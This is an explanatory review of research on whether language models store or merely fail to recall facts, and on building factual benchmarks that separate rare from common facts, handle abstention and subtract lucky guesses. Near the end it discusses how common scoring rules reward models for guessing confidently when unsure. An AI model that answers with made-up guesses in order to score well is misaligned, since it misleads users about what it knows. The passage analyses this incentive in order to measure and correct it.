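*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) looked for features that distinguish refusals from wrong answers. Among 32,768 features of a small model, one produced the opening word of a refusal, typically "As". No comparable feature marked wrong answers, and the features most typical of wrong answers reflected the topic or the phrasing. This fits Anthropic's account, in which a model needs no special mechanism to give a false answer once nothing triggers a refusal. But Ferrando and colleagues, who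 compared wrong answers with right ones, found a feature in an older Gemma chat model that helped predict errors. Given one right and one wrong answer, it would identify the wrong one about 73 percent of the time.

### What "retrieval" can mean here

It is reasonable to say that GPT-2 and GPT-J "retrieve" facts, since a name activates associations in their parameters and the rest of the question selects one of them. But the word should not suggest that each fact has a separate record that someone could find, read and correct in one place. The signal for an unfamiliar name is also less specific than an empty database cell, because it concerns the person rather than a particular fact.

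Finding this computation also does not show that the model learned the fact from text that stated it. Geva and colleagues' 2023 study covered only correct answers, and some of those could have been lucky guesses. The model could use the same steps to guess a birthplace from an Italian-sounding name. Adding noise to the name would destroy that guess just as it destroys a learned answer, and restoring the right vector would bring the guess back.

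## Tests that separate a stored fact from a recalled one

When a model answers a question wrongly, it may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned the fact but failed to recall it for that question. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, by Calderon and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion, describes a test that does. The test uses only the model's answers, so it works on commercial models whose parameters and training text are secret.

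### Ten questions about one fact

The test, WikiProfile, covers 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. A program built on Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the facts, wrote the questions and used web searches to remove questions with several possible answers. One of the paper's examples is the first concert of the rock band Oasis, at the Boardwalk club in Manchester. For a fact like this, the ten questions are:

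| Questions | What the model gets | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | A text about Oasis that stops just before the name of the venue | The Boardwalk |
| Question in context | The same text, with a question in place of the unfinished sentence | The Boardwalk |
| Two direct questions | Where did Oasis play their first show? (in two wordings) | The Boardwalk |
| Two reverse questions | Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk? (in two wordings) | Oasis |
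| Four multiple-choice questions | The direct and reverse questions, each with four options | As above |

Each model answers every question eight times, and another model marks the answers. Leaving out replies that are vague or only partly right, the grade for a question is

grade = correct / (correct + incorrect)

A model has *encoded* a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the first two questions, which resemble the text it probably trained on. It *knows* the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four direct and reverse questions. The multiple-choice questions measure recognition separately.

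Suppose a model names the Boardwalk in six of its eight completions, a grade of 0.75, so it has encoded the fact. When asked directly where Oasis first played, it names the Boardwalk only three times out of eight, a grade of 0.375. It therefore does not know the fact in this strict sense, even if it answers the other three questions perfectly. The researchers then repeat the four questions with reasoning switched on, so that the model generates intermediate text before its answer. They always test encoding without reasoning, because a model that reasons might work out the answer from other facts.

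The results place each fact in one of five profiles:

- Encoding failure: the model has not encoded the fact and does not know it.
- Recall failure: it has encoded the fact but does not know it, even with reasoning.
- Recall with reasoning: it has encoded the fact but knows it only with reasoning.
- Direct recall: it has encoded the fact and knows it without reasoning.
- Inference without encoding: it has not encoded the fact but knows it with reasoning.

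### What strong models store and what they recall

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for six of them.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with reasoning | Direct recall | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
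| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 65.7 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98 percent of the facts and GPT-5 95 percent. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26 percent of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34 percent. With reasoning, these shares fell to 11 and 12 percent, still more than twice the share of facts each model had not encoded.

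The size of this gap depends on how strictly knowing is defined. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded and failed on the other 17 percent or so. The failure rate doubles to the headline figure of about 35 percent when the model must also answer the reverse questions. Someone who asks only direct questions, such as where Oasis first played, would therefore run into the problem about half as often as that figure suggests.

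Size improved both storage and recall in the Gemma 3 family. Between the smallest and largest models, encoding failures fell from 85 to 23 percent, and the share of encoded facts recalled directly rose from 6 to 47 percent. Calderon and colleagues also conclude that a larger model stores more facts without necessarily recalling them better, and recall failures did rise from 13 to 32 percent. But a model can have a recall failure only on a fact it has encoded, and the largest model had encoded over five times as many facts as the smallest.

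### Popular and rare facts

The researchers then compared facts from the most and least viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro, in percent:

| | Most viewed pages | Least viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5 | 94.5 |
| Encoded facts recalled directly | 84.6 | 63.3 |
| Encoded facts recalled with or without reasoning | 95.9 | 83.4 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all facts that the model recalled directly, which was 84 percent for popular facts and 60 percent for rare ones. If the model had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones but recalled them at the same rate, the 60 percent would have risen only to 63. Most of the 24-point difference therefore comes from recall. The gap in recall was also larger than the gap in encoding in ten of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which had not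 encoded many of the rare facts.

In these results, frequency seems to have much more influence on whether Gemini 3 Pro can access a fact than on whether it has stored it. This changes how to interpret Kandpal and colleagues' finding that accuracy rises with the number of relevant documents, which had looked like a limit on what models memorise. A weak form of the frequency account still holds, since models answer questions about popular facts correctly more often. But when a strong model gets a rare fact wrong, the error is no longer good evidence that it never learned the fact.

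Part of the contrast could come from the scoring rules, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four of another set. Suppose that popular facts had a 93 percent chance of passing each of these six questions and rare facts a 77 percent chance, all independently. Then 99.5 percent of popular facts and 94.7 percent of rare ones would count as encoded, almost exactly the real figures, while 75 and 35 percent would count as known. The gap would be small in storage and large in recall, even though no question was harder than any other. The effect is much smaller in real models, which tend to get related questions right or wrong together. Still, the 5-point and 21-point gaps are not measurements on the same scale.

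The passage in the encoding questions, typically about 100 words long, may also help a model guess. For example, a passage that describes Oasis as a Manchester band narrows the answer down to that city's venues. Calderon and colleagues tried to choose facts that a reader could not guess from the passage. The smallest Gemma model encoded only 14 percent of them, so the passages do not make the answers obvious, but a stronger model may guess better.

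The results with reasoning are some evidence that the encoding questions measure more than guessing. Without the passage, models trained to reason recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but did not know directly, compared with at most 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded. Easily guessed answers might also produce some of this pattern.

Another weakness is that the test uses page views, a measure of popularity, as a proxy for frequency. The researchers expect a direct measure of frequency to show stronger trends. Even the least viewed pages are on Wikipedia, which developers tend to favour in training and other websites copy, so a "rare" fact in this test may appear in training text far more often than a notary's birthplace in a parish register. WikiProfile therefore shows that strong models store nearly all of a set of encyclopedia facts, but not that they store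 most long-tail facts.

### Learning how to produce an answer

A controlled experiment shows more directly that a model can store a fact but be unable to produce it. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on 1,000 invented capitals. One copy trained only on statements such as "The capital of A is B." The other also trained on the same facts in four other forms, including questions and dialogue.

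Both copies then received identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all in the form of statements, and learned to complete such statements correctly more than 99 percent of the time. The researchers then prompted both with a list entry, "- Capital of X:", which neither copy had trained on. The copy that had trained only on statements gave the right capital 0.0 percent of the time, while the other copy did so 97.7 percent of the time.

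Four times as much training on the new facts left the first copy's accuracy on the list form at zero. Earlier training that gave every country the wrong capital still raised accuracy on the list form to 63.9 percent, so the model must have learned something about responding to such prompts that did not depend on the facts being true. Jang and colleagues also raised that accuracy from 0.0 to 96.3 percent without any training, by replacing the internal vector just before the answer with the one from a statement.

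The two copies had equal exposure to the new facts, so frequency cannot explain the difference between them. The experiment does not explain the popularity gap, however. Practice with one form of question helped with facts that had never appeared in that form, so it should help with both rare and popular facts. Popular facts may have an advantage because they appear in more varied text. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, such variety made invented facts much easier to recall.

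### Recognising an answer and producing it

In WikiProfile, GPT-5 answered the direct questions for 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded and the reverse questions for 74 percent. When models could choose from four options, however, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about as hard for the other four. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* therefore treats the reversal curse as a failure of recall.

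That conclusion goes further than the evidence. When "Oasis" is one of the options, the name is already in the prompt, so the model can use an association it learned that runs from Oasis to the Boardwalk and doesn't need one that runs the other way. The result shows that the model stored the fact in some form, but not that it stored it in both directions.

Models can also get many multiple-choice questions right without having learned the fact. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 in *LUMOS* on events after its release. They removed every question that any of three versions had answered correctly at least once in 11 attempts without seeing the options. On the remaining questions, the 32-billion-parameter version still chose the right option about 44 percent of the time.

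Models also seem to need less exposure to a fact to recognize it than to produce it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 150 invented facts, each in ten wordings. The models consistently learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce it. When the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) similarly reports that models fine-tuned on medical questions recognized other facts about as well as before but became worse at recalling them.

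The same difference appears in commercial models. GPT 5.4 was right 50 percent of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When shown a score, it accepted a correct one 80 percent of the time and rejected a wrong one 88 percent of the time. Davidson and colleagues also tested share prices, which many sources report, and lottery numbers, which few do. For the better-covered subjects, the models started to recognise the answers, and then to produce them, at earlier dates.

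These findings suggest a simpler explanation than a lost key. Each exposure might strengthen a fact a little. A low strength would be enough to recognise the answer or complete a familiar passage, but answering an unfamiliar question would take a higher one. A rare fact in Gemini 3 Pro could then fall between the two levels. If so, "storage" and "access" are two levels of the same strength, which frequency affects. Jang's experiment shows that this cannot be the whole explanation, because its two copies learned the new facts equally well by every measure the researchers tried.

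A model also does not necessarily have one stored copy of each fact. Elhelo and colleagues looked for the components that a model needs to answer about one fact in one format, such as an open question about France's official language. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, removing these components reduced accuracy on that fact in that format by 29 to 89 percent. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by no more than 8 percent. A model may therefore use different parameters to recognise an answer than to produce it.

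### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured stored knowledge from inside the network instead. For about 1,700 questions, they sampled 1,000 answers from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then scored every answer and calculated

K = correctly ordered pairs / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

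so K is 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. They compared scores from the model's output, such as the probability of each answer, with scores from a simple classifier, or probe, that reads the network's internal vectors.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called B58, and Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. There were two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by probability placed the right answer higher in three of the eight pairs (K = 0.375), while ranking them with the probe did so in all eight (K = 1).

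On average, K was 40 percent higher with the probe than with the best score from the output, with differences ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. In 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Selecting the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. Accuracy would have been 32.0 percent if the correct answers missing from the samples had been added.

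These results support the idea that models store facts they do not express, but a probe has an easier task than the model. The probe receives the correct answer and only has to rank it, which is again a form of recognition. As *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out, probes show that information is available in a network, but not that the network uses it. Calderon and colleagues' tests avoid that problem because the model itself has to produce the answer.

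Ye and colleagues used probes on rare facts in OLMo 2, measuring rarity by counts from its training text instead of page views. For entities whose names appeared exactly once, a probe scored 84 percent, while the model answered 54 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly. The gap was smaller in larger versions of the model. This study comes closest to replicating the popularity result with real counts, but the two percentages are not on the same scale. A probe can also score well by detecting the model's uncertainty, without any information about the right answer. Gekhman and colleagues designed K to reduce this problem by comparing answers to the same question.

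### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

In WikiProfile, reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest, even though recalling where a band first played, unlike solving a mathematical problem, involves no steps to work through. For Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning added 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. It also reduced GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

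In models trained to reason, reasoning also made right answers more consistent. Calderon and colleagues therefore ruled out the possibility that it helps these models mainly by making their answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right by luck. Gemma 3 models, which the researchers only prompted to think step by step, more often gave at least one right answer in eight tries but were less often right nearly every time.

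Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two ways reasoning helps. The first is extra computation. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on EntityQuestions, a set with simple wording. A single "Let me think." helped less. Beyond about 2,000 tokens on SimpleQA-Verified, more filler made the results worse.

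The second is that related facts make the answer easier to recall. The model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but when allowed to reason, it listed the kings in order and got the right one, Birendra. When the researchers switched reasoning off and gave it the list without the tenth king, it still answered correctly. Filler of the same length did not help. Across both question sets, lists of related facts helped more than filler after any statement of the answer was removed from them.

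The model generates these related facts itself, so they can be wrong. On EntityQuestions, 71.1 percent of answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, and 32.2 percent when at least one was false. Much of that difference arises because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared several attempts at the same question.

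Work by Elhelo and colleagues suggests another possible reason, which is that reasoning gives a model access to versions of a fact that it learned for other kinds of question. When they removed the components for a fact in one format from a Gemma 2 model, direct accuracy fell by 20 to 72 percent, but accuracy with reasoning fell by only 12 to 30 percent. Removing the components for another format harmed answers with reasoning more than direct answers.

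Models may not make full use of reasoning when they recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that models that already reason by default recalled facts better when explicitly told to think step by step, and that reinforcement learning also improved their recall. But Davidson and colleagues found that greater reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to how often GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 gave the correct share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. A model can recall the tenth king of Nepal by listing the first nine, but few related facts would help it recall the score of a particular game.

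## How to test factual knowledge apart from frequency

No test can remove the influence of frequency from a model's factual knowledge, because repetition in the training text is one of the reasons the model has that knowledge. If a model knows Einstein's birthday but not a parish notary's, a good test should show the difference. An evaluator can measure accuracy separately for common and rare facts to see how it varies with exposure. The evaluator can also estimate how many right answers came from base-rate guessing and subtract them.

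A single average score does not separate a model's factual knowledge from the effect of frequency. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue that current evaluation methods hide how models perform on rare facts.

### What existing tests do about frequency

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on 16 kinds of fact, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. It uses the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article as a proxy for popularity. GPT-3 answered 35 percent of all the questions correctly, but its davinci-003 version answered only 19 percent of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. GPT-Neo, a much smaller model with 6 billion parameters, did almost as well on those, at 15 percent. The paper predicted that larger models would remain weak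 on such facts. That now looks too pessimistic, at least for facts on Wikipedia, since Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled about 60 percent of the WikiProfile facts from the least viewed pages.

PopQA's results also show signs of guessing. Accuracy rose with popularity for almost every kind of fact. The exception was questions about which country something belongs to, where accuracy was high throughout, probably because names often reveal the answer. When a question had few possible answers, models often gave the most common one, such as "red" for a colour, and the accuracy figures include these guesses.

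In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) divided facts into three bands by the popularity of their subjects. They ranked the subjects of each type and split the list so that each band had about a third of the total popularity. For films, which they ranked by IMDb votes, the "head" had 767 titles, the "torso" 4,113 and the "tail" 7.5 million. They wrote the same number of questions from each template for every band, 18,171 in all, and told the models to answer "unsure" when they were not confident.

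| Model and band | Right (percent) | Wrong (percent) | Unsure or empty (percent) | Right among answers given (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40.3 | 23.3 | 36.4 | 63 |
| GPT-4, torso | 33.4 | 19.7 | 46.9 | 63 |
| GPT-4, tail | 19.0 | 15.9 | 65.1 | 54 |
| Llama 2 70B, head | 16.2 | 30.3 | 53.5 | 35 |
| Llama 2 70B, torso | 13.2 | 33.0 | 53.8 | 29 |
| Llama 2 70B, tail | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.3 | 14 |

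GPT-4's accuracy fell by half between the most popular subjects and the most obscure, mostly because it abstained more often. When it answered, it was right nearly as often about obscure subjects as about popular ones. Llama 2 abstained about equally often in every popularity band but made more mistakes about obscure subjects. An accuracy curve alone would make the two models look alike, so a test also needs to report abstentions for each band.

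Most questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark concern obscure facts, but they are not grouped into frequency bands, and nobody has measured how obscure each one is. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes 4,326 short questions, hard enough that GPT-4o and Claude scored below 50 percent at the time. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) corrected or removed faulty questions and thinned out repetitive ones, leaving 1,000. The original had, for example, 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities.

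*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents four tests, including Google's FACTS Parametric, which starts from questions that reflect the interests of many users. Such questions tend to be about popular and easy topics, so the researchers picked the least frequent topics among them. One of the resulting 2,104 questions asks who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*. Every answer appears in Wikipedia, which is almost certainly in the training text of all large models, so a model that answers incorrectly has probably still encountered the fact.

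Both SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric favour questions that other models got wrong. FACTS kept a question only if none of five open models had answered it correctly. This filtering removes some questions that a model can get right by luck, for example by guessing "Florence" when asked about an obscure Italian. But it also removes most of the popular facts needed to measure how much worse models do on rare ones. It may also disadvantage the models used as filters. GPT-4o was one of three used for SimpleQA Verified, and it scored 3.5 points lower there than on the original SimpleQA.

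AA-Omniscience comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built the original set of 6,000 questions with a program that drew on authoritative sources in 42 topics, including law, health and software. They chose the questions by topic and difficulty, not frequency. The test tells models to answer only if they are confident, and calculates

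net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

so a model that always abstains scores 0. When the test came out, that would have earned fourth place among the 36 models tested.

### Recent scores and abstention rates

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions from AA-Omniscience that had become too easy. According to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on the new version as of about the start of November, with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 percent. Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had led in September with 44, but on the older questions.

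The two leading Claude and Gemini results come from very different behaviour. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11 percent, which here means that 11 percent of the questions it failed to answer correctly got a wrong answer instead of an abstention or a partly correct answer. If *c* is the share of right answers and *w* the share of wrong ones, then

c − w = 0.54 and w = 0.11 × (1 − c)

which gives c ≈ 0.59 and w ≈ 0.05. Gemini therefore answered about 59 percent of the questions correctly and 5 percent wrongly, and mostly abstained on the rest. For Claude Fable 5.1, an accuracy of 68 percent and a net score of 46 imply that it answered 22 percent of all the questions wrongly. It knew or guessed more of the answers but made over four times as many mistakes. On the older questions, Claude Fable 5.1 had abstained on only 6.6 percent and Claude Opus 5 on 12.2 percent, according to figures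 from Artificial Analysis (2026).

A low hallucination rate alone is not evidence of knowledge. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent, so it must have abstained or given a partial answer on nearly every question it did not get right.

Published results for the other two tests are older, from September 2025 for SimpleQA Verified and December 2025 for FACTS.

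| Test and model | Right (percent) | Abstained (percent) | Right among answers given (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 | 50.9 | 5.4 | 53.8 |
| SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 64.5 | 54.1 |
| FACTS Parametric, Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 1.4 | 77.6 |
| FACTS Parametric, GPT-5 | 55.7 | 13.3 | 64.3 |
| FACTS Parametric, Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5 | 14.0 | 35.5 |
| FACTS Parametric, GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.6 | 49.6 |

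GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were right equally often when they answered SimpleQA Verified questions, but Claude answered only about a third of the questions, presumably those it was surest of. Their equal accuracy on the questions they answered therefore does not show that they knew equally much. Claude's accuracy of 19.2 percent across all questions also does not show how many it would have got right if it had tried them all.

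All these scores also mix facts of different frequencies. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that larger open models generally have higher accuracy on AA-Omniscience, in line with Smith and colleagues' results. However, the test cannot show whether the extra correct answers are about rare or common facts.

### Choosing facts by frequency

To chart the exposure effect, an evaluator needs facts from across the frequency range. If the training text is public, it is best to group facts into bands by the number of documents that support them. Each band can cover a factor of ten, such as 1 to 9 documents or 10 to 99, which suits a relationship that follows the logarithm of the count. A separate band for facts with no supporting documents would test the jump between zero and one that the statistical theory predicts. An entity linker can find documents that mention both the subject and the answer,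 but someone should read a sample from each band, because only a third of the documents Kandpal and colleagues checked contained enough information to answer the question.

For commercial models, whose training text is secret, evaluators have to estimate frequency from proxies, preferably several, such as page views, the number of Wikipedia links to the subject's article, and co-occurrence counts from an open corpus. The co-occurrence counts are probably the best of these, since Kandpal and colleagues found that facts have similar frequency rankings in different corpora. Page views measure what people read rather than what they write, so an actor in this month's news may have many views but appear in little of the training text. Facts on which the proxies disagree should go into a separate group.

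The popularity of a subject can also differ greatly from the frequency of a fact about it. Edinburgh Castle is famous, but few documents give its exact number of visitors in 2018, which is the answer to one SimpleQA question. PopQA and Head-to-Tail sort questions by the subject's popularity, so they would class this one as popular. Frequency also varies by language, and a fact that is common in Arabic text may be rare in English. Badhe and colleagues write that models are much more accurate about the holidays of the United States than about those of regions with less online presence, such as Sub-Saharan Africa. An evaluator should therefore record the language and region of each fact along with its frequency.

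Critics can fairly object that all these proxies are noisy. Suppose a model answers 70 percent of questions about common facts and 20 percent of questions about rare ones, but the proxy puts a fifth of the questions in each band that belong in the other. The measured scores would be

0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60 percent for the "common" band

0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 70 = 30 percent for the "rare" band

and a true gap of 50 points would look like one of 30. Random errors in the proxy therefore usually make the curve too flat, and a flat curve is weak evidence that frequency has no effect. More proxies can reduce the noise but cannot reveal the actual fact counts. Unless developers publish these, a test of a commercial model shows how accuracy varies with popularity, not how much the model gains from each exposure.

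### Matching the questions

The bands must also contain the same mix of question types. Suppose a model correctly answers 80 percent of questions about countries and 20 percent of questions about film directors, regardless of frequency. If three quarters of the common questions are about directors and three quarters of the rare ones are about countries, the model will score 35 percent on common facts and 65 percent on rare ones. Using each template equally often in every band, as Sun and colleagues did, prevents this.

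Difficulty is harder to match across frequency bands. The evaluator can balance the type of answer, the number of plausible answers and the precision required, and describe each person in a question well enough to distinguish them from others with the same name. People who have the relevant document in front of them should find the questions in each band about equally easy. An evaluator who wants to measure how accuracy changes with frequency should keep questions that models already answer correctly, since dropping them would remove mainly common facts.

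Grading rules need the same care. PopQA accepts any reply that contains the right answer, so a model could score by listing several cities. Haas and colleagues require a model that names several candidates to commit to one. They also accept a range of values for some numbers. One model gave the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle as 2,111,532, and the original grading marked it wrong because the recorded figure is 2,111,578. The new version accepts anything within about 5 percent. This is fairer, but a wide range makes guessing easier, so the rules should be equally lenient in every band.

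### Measuring the guesses

Two simple baselines show how many questions can be answered correctly without knowing the facts. The first always gives the most common answer for the relation, such as the most common birthplace. The evaluator should find that answer from a separate set of facts, because otherwise the baseline uses information from the test. The second, from Kang and Choi, gives the answer that appears with the subject in the most documents. It requires an open corpus, but a public corpus can be used if the model's training corpus is secret.

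If a model guesses whenever it does not know, and its guesses are right a fraction *g* of the time, then its accuracy *a* and the fraction *k* of facts that it knows are related by

a = k + (1 − k) × g, so k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

For example, if a model's accuracy is 40 percent and the baseline is 25 percent, the model knows about 20 percent of the facts. The formula does not work for a model that often abstains, and it overestimates knowledge if the model guesses better than the baseline, for instance by using clues in people's names.

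Questions the baselines get wrong provide a more direct check. Sun and colleagues give an example from Head-to-Tail in which GPT-4 was asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. It named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel of that title, instead of Stuart Woods. Each band should include enough of these questions to score them separately. A model that does well when the most common answer is right but badly when it is wrong is mostly guessing, regardless of its average score.

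Questions about invented people can show how a particular model guesses. If a model names Florence as the birthplace of 10 out of 100 invented people with Italian names, it would probably guess correctly for about 10 percent of obscure Italians who really were born there. This estimate accounts for clues in names, which the simple baselines ignore. The same questions also show how often the model answers when it should abstain. The invented names should not resemble those of famous people, because recent models often confuse the two.

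Evaluators who can train a model themselves have a stronger control. They can add invented biographies to the training text, each a known number of times, then check that their test shows the expected relationship between exposures and accuracy.

### Asking more than once

A model that knows a fact should be able to give it when the question is worded differently. *When Not to Trust Language Models* reports that PopQA results changed little between templates, but Heinzerling and Inui's experiment showed that accuracy on individual facts can depend heavily on wording. Each fact should therefore be tested with several direct wordings and at least one reversed question. The reverse of the question about Dante would need more detail, such as his profession and year of birth, because "Who was born in Florence?" has too many right answers.

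A negated question works best when paired with its direct version. An evaluator might ask whether Dante was born in Florence and, separately, whether it is false that he was born there. A model that ignores the negation will answer "yes" both times and get only the first question right. If a pair counts only when both answers are correct, that model scores zero, and random guessing scores 25 percent instead of 50. Evaluators should keep the scores for direct, reversed and negated questions separate, because frequency can affect each differently.

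Repeating a question helps to expose guesses. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January (the real date is in autumn). This variation suggests that the model has no stored answer. But a consistent answer does not prove knowledge, because a model may make the same guess every time. AA-Omniscience runs each question only once because its total score barely changed when the researchers repeated the test ten times. One run is enough to rank models, but not to decide whether a model knows a particular fact, since changes in individual answers can cancel out in the total.

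Text generation settings can also affect whether a model states rare facts. Badhe and colleagues note that some common sampling methods discard all but the most probable tokens, so a correct but improbable answer may never appear.

The evaluator also has to make sure that the answers come from the model's own parameters. Haas and colleagues report that models with search and other tools get nearly everything in SimpleQA Verified right. A service may also pass some questions to another model. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, safety filters sent about 8 percent of tasks across all its tests to Claude Opus 4.8. Most of these were scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. Answers from the substitute model should not count towards the original model's curve.

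### Reporting a curve instead of an average

Suppose a test has 800 questions about popular facts and 200 about rare ones, and two models get these results:

| | Popular facts | Rare facts | Average over all questions | Average with equal weight for each band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% (560 right) | 20% (40 right) | 60% | 45% |
| Model B | 62.5% (500 right) | 50% (100 right) | 60% | 56% |

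Both models answer 600 of the 1,000 questions correctly, so they tie on the usual average. Weighting each band equally instead puts model B 11 points ahead. Only the separate scores for each band show that model A is better on popular facts and much worse on rare ones.

Subtracting guesses can widen the gap further. If the baseline gets 10 percent of the popular questions and 15 percent of the rare ones right, the formula for *k* gives model A 67 percent on popular facts and 6 percent on rare ones, compared with 58 and 41 percent for model B. About 14 of model A's 20 percentage points on rare facts would then come from guesses.

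A full report would show accuracy, errors and abstentions for each frequency band, with the baselines on the same chart. It should also include margins of error. A score of 50 percent on 200 questions has a margin of about 7 percentage points either way, so each band needs at least a few hundred questions.

If users mostly ask about popular things, developers can weight the curve by what users actually ask rather than replace it with an average. If 95 percent of a product's questions are about popular facts, model A would get 67.5 percent of all questions right and model B 61.9 percent. Model A comes out ahead whenever popular facts make up more than 80 percent of the questions. A medical or legal service may have a very different mix of questions from a general chatbot, and its developers can apply their own weights to the same curve. Each mistake about an obscure fact may also do more harm,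 because users are less likely to notice it.

### Scoring with a stated confidence target

The usual scoring rule gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model should always guess under this rule. Even a birthday picked at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point, which is more than abstaining earns. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, while the tenth gave partial credit. Training models to do well on such tests therefore rewards base-rate guessing, and an evaluator who uses this rule will have more guesses to subtract.

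Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in the instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If the probability that an answer is right is *p*, its expected score is

E = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining only if E is above 0. Multiplying both sides by 1 − t, which is positive, gives

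p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0

The two terms containing *pt* cancel, leaving p − t > 0. A model therefore gains by answering exactly when its chance of being right is above *t*.

At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. Kalai and colleagues print 2, which must be a slip, because a penalty of 2 corresponds to t = 2/3. The difference changes what a model should do when its answer has a 70 percent chance of being right. With a penalty of 2, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1, so the model should answer even though 70 percent is below the stated target. With the correct penalty of 3, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain.

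The choice of target can reverse a ranking. The next table shows scores, in points per 100 questions, after applying different penalties to the shares of right and wrong answers calculated above for AA-Omniscience. These scores could be off by a few points because the published figures are rounded.

| Confidence target | Penalty for an error | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
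| 0 | 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 45 | 2 |

Claude Fable 5.1 leads if wrong answers lose no points and falls far behind if each loses 3 points. The last row is unfair to both models, however, because the instructions didn't state that penalty, and stating it might have led them to abstain more often. This is why Kalai and colleagues want the target to appear in the prompt. Some school exams likewise state how many marks students lose for a wrong answer.

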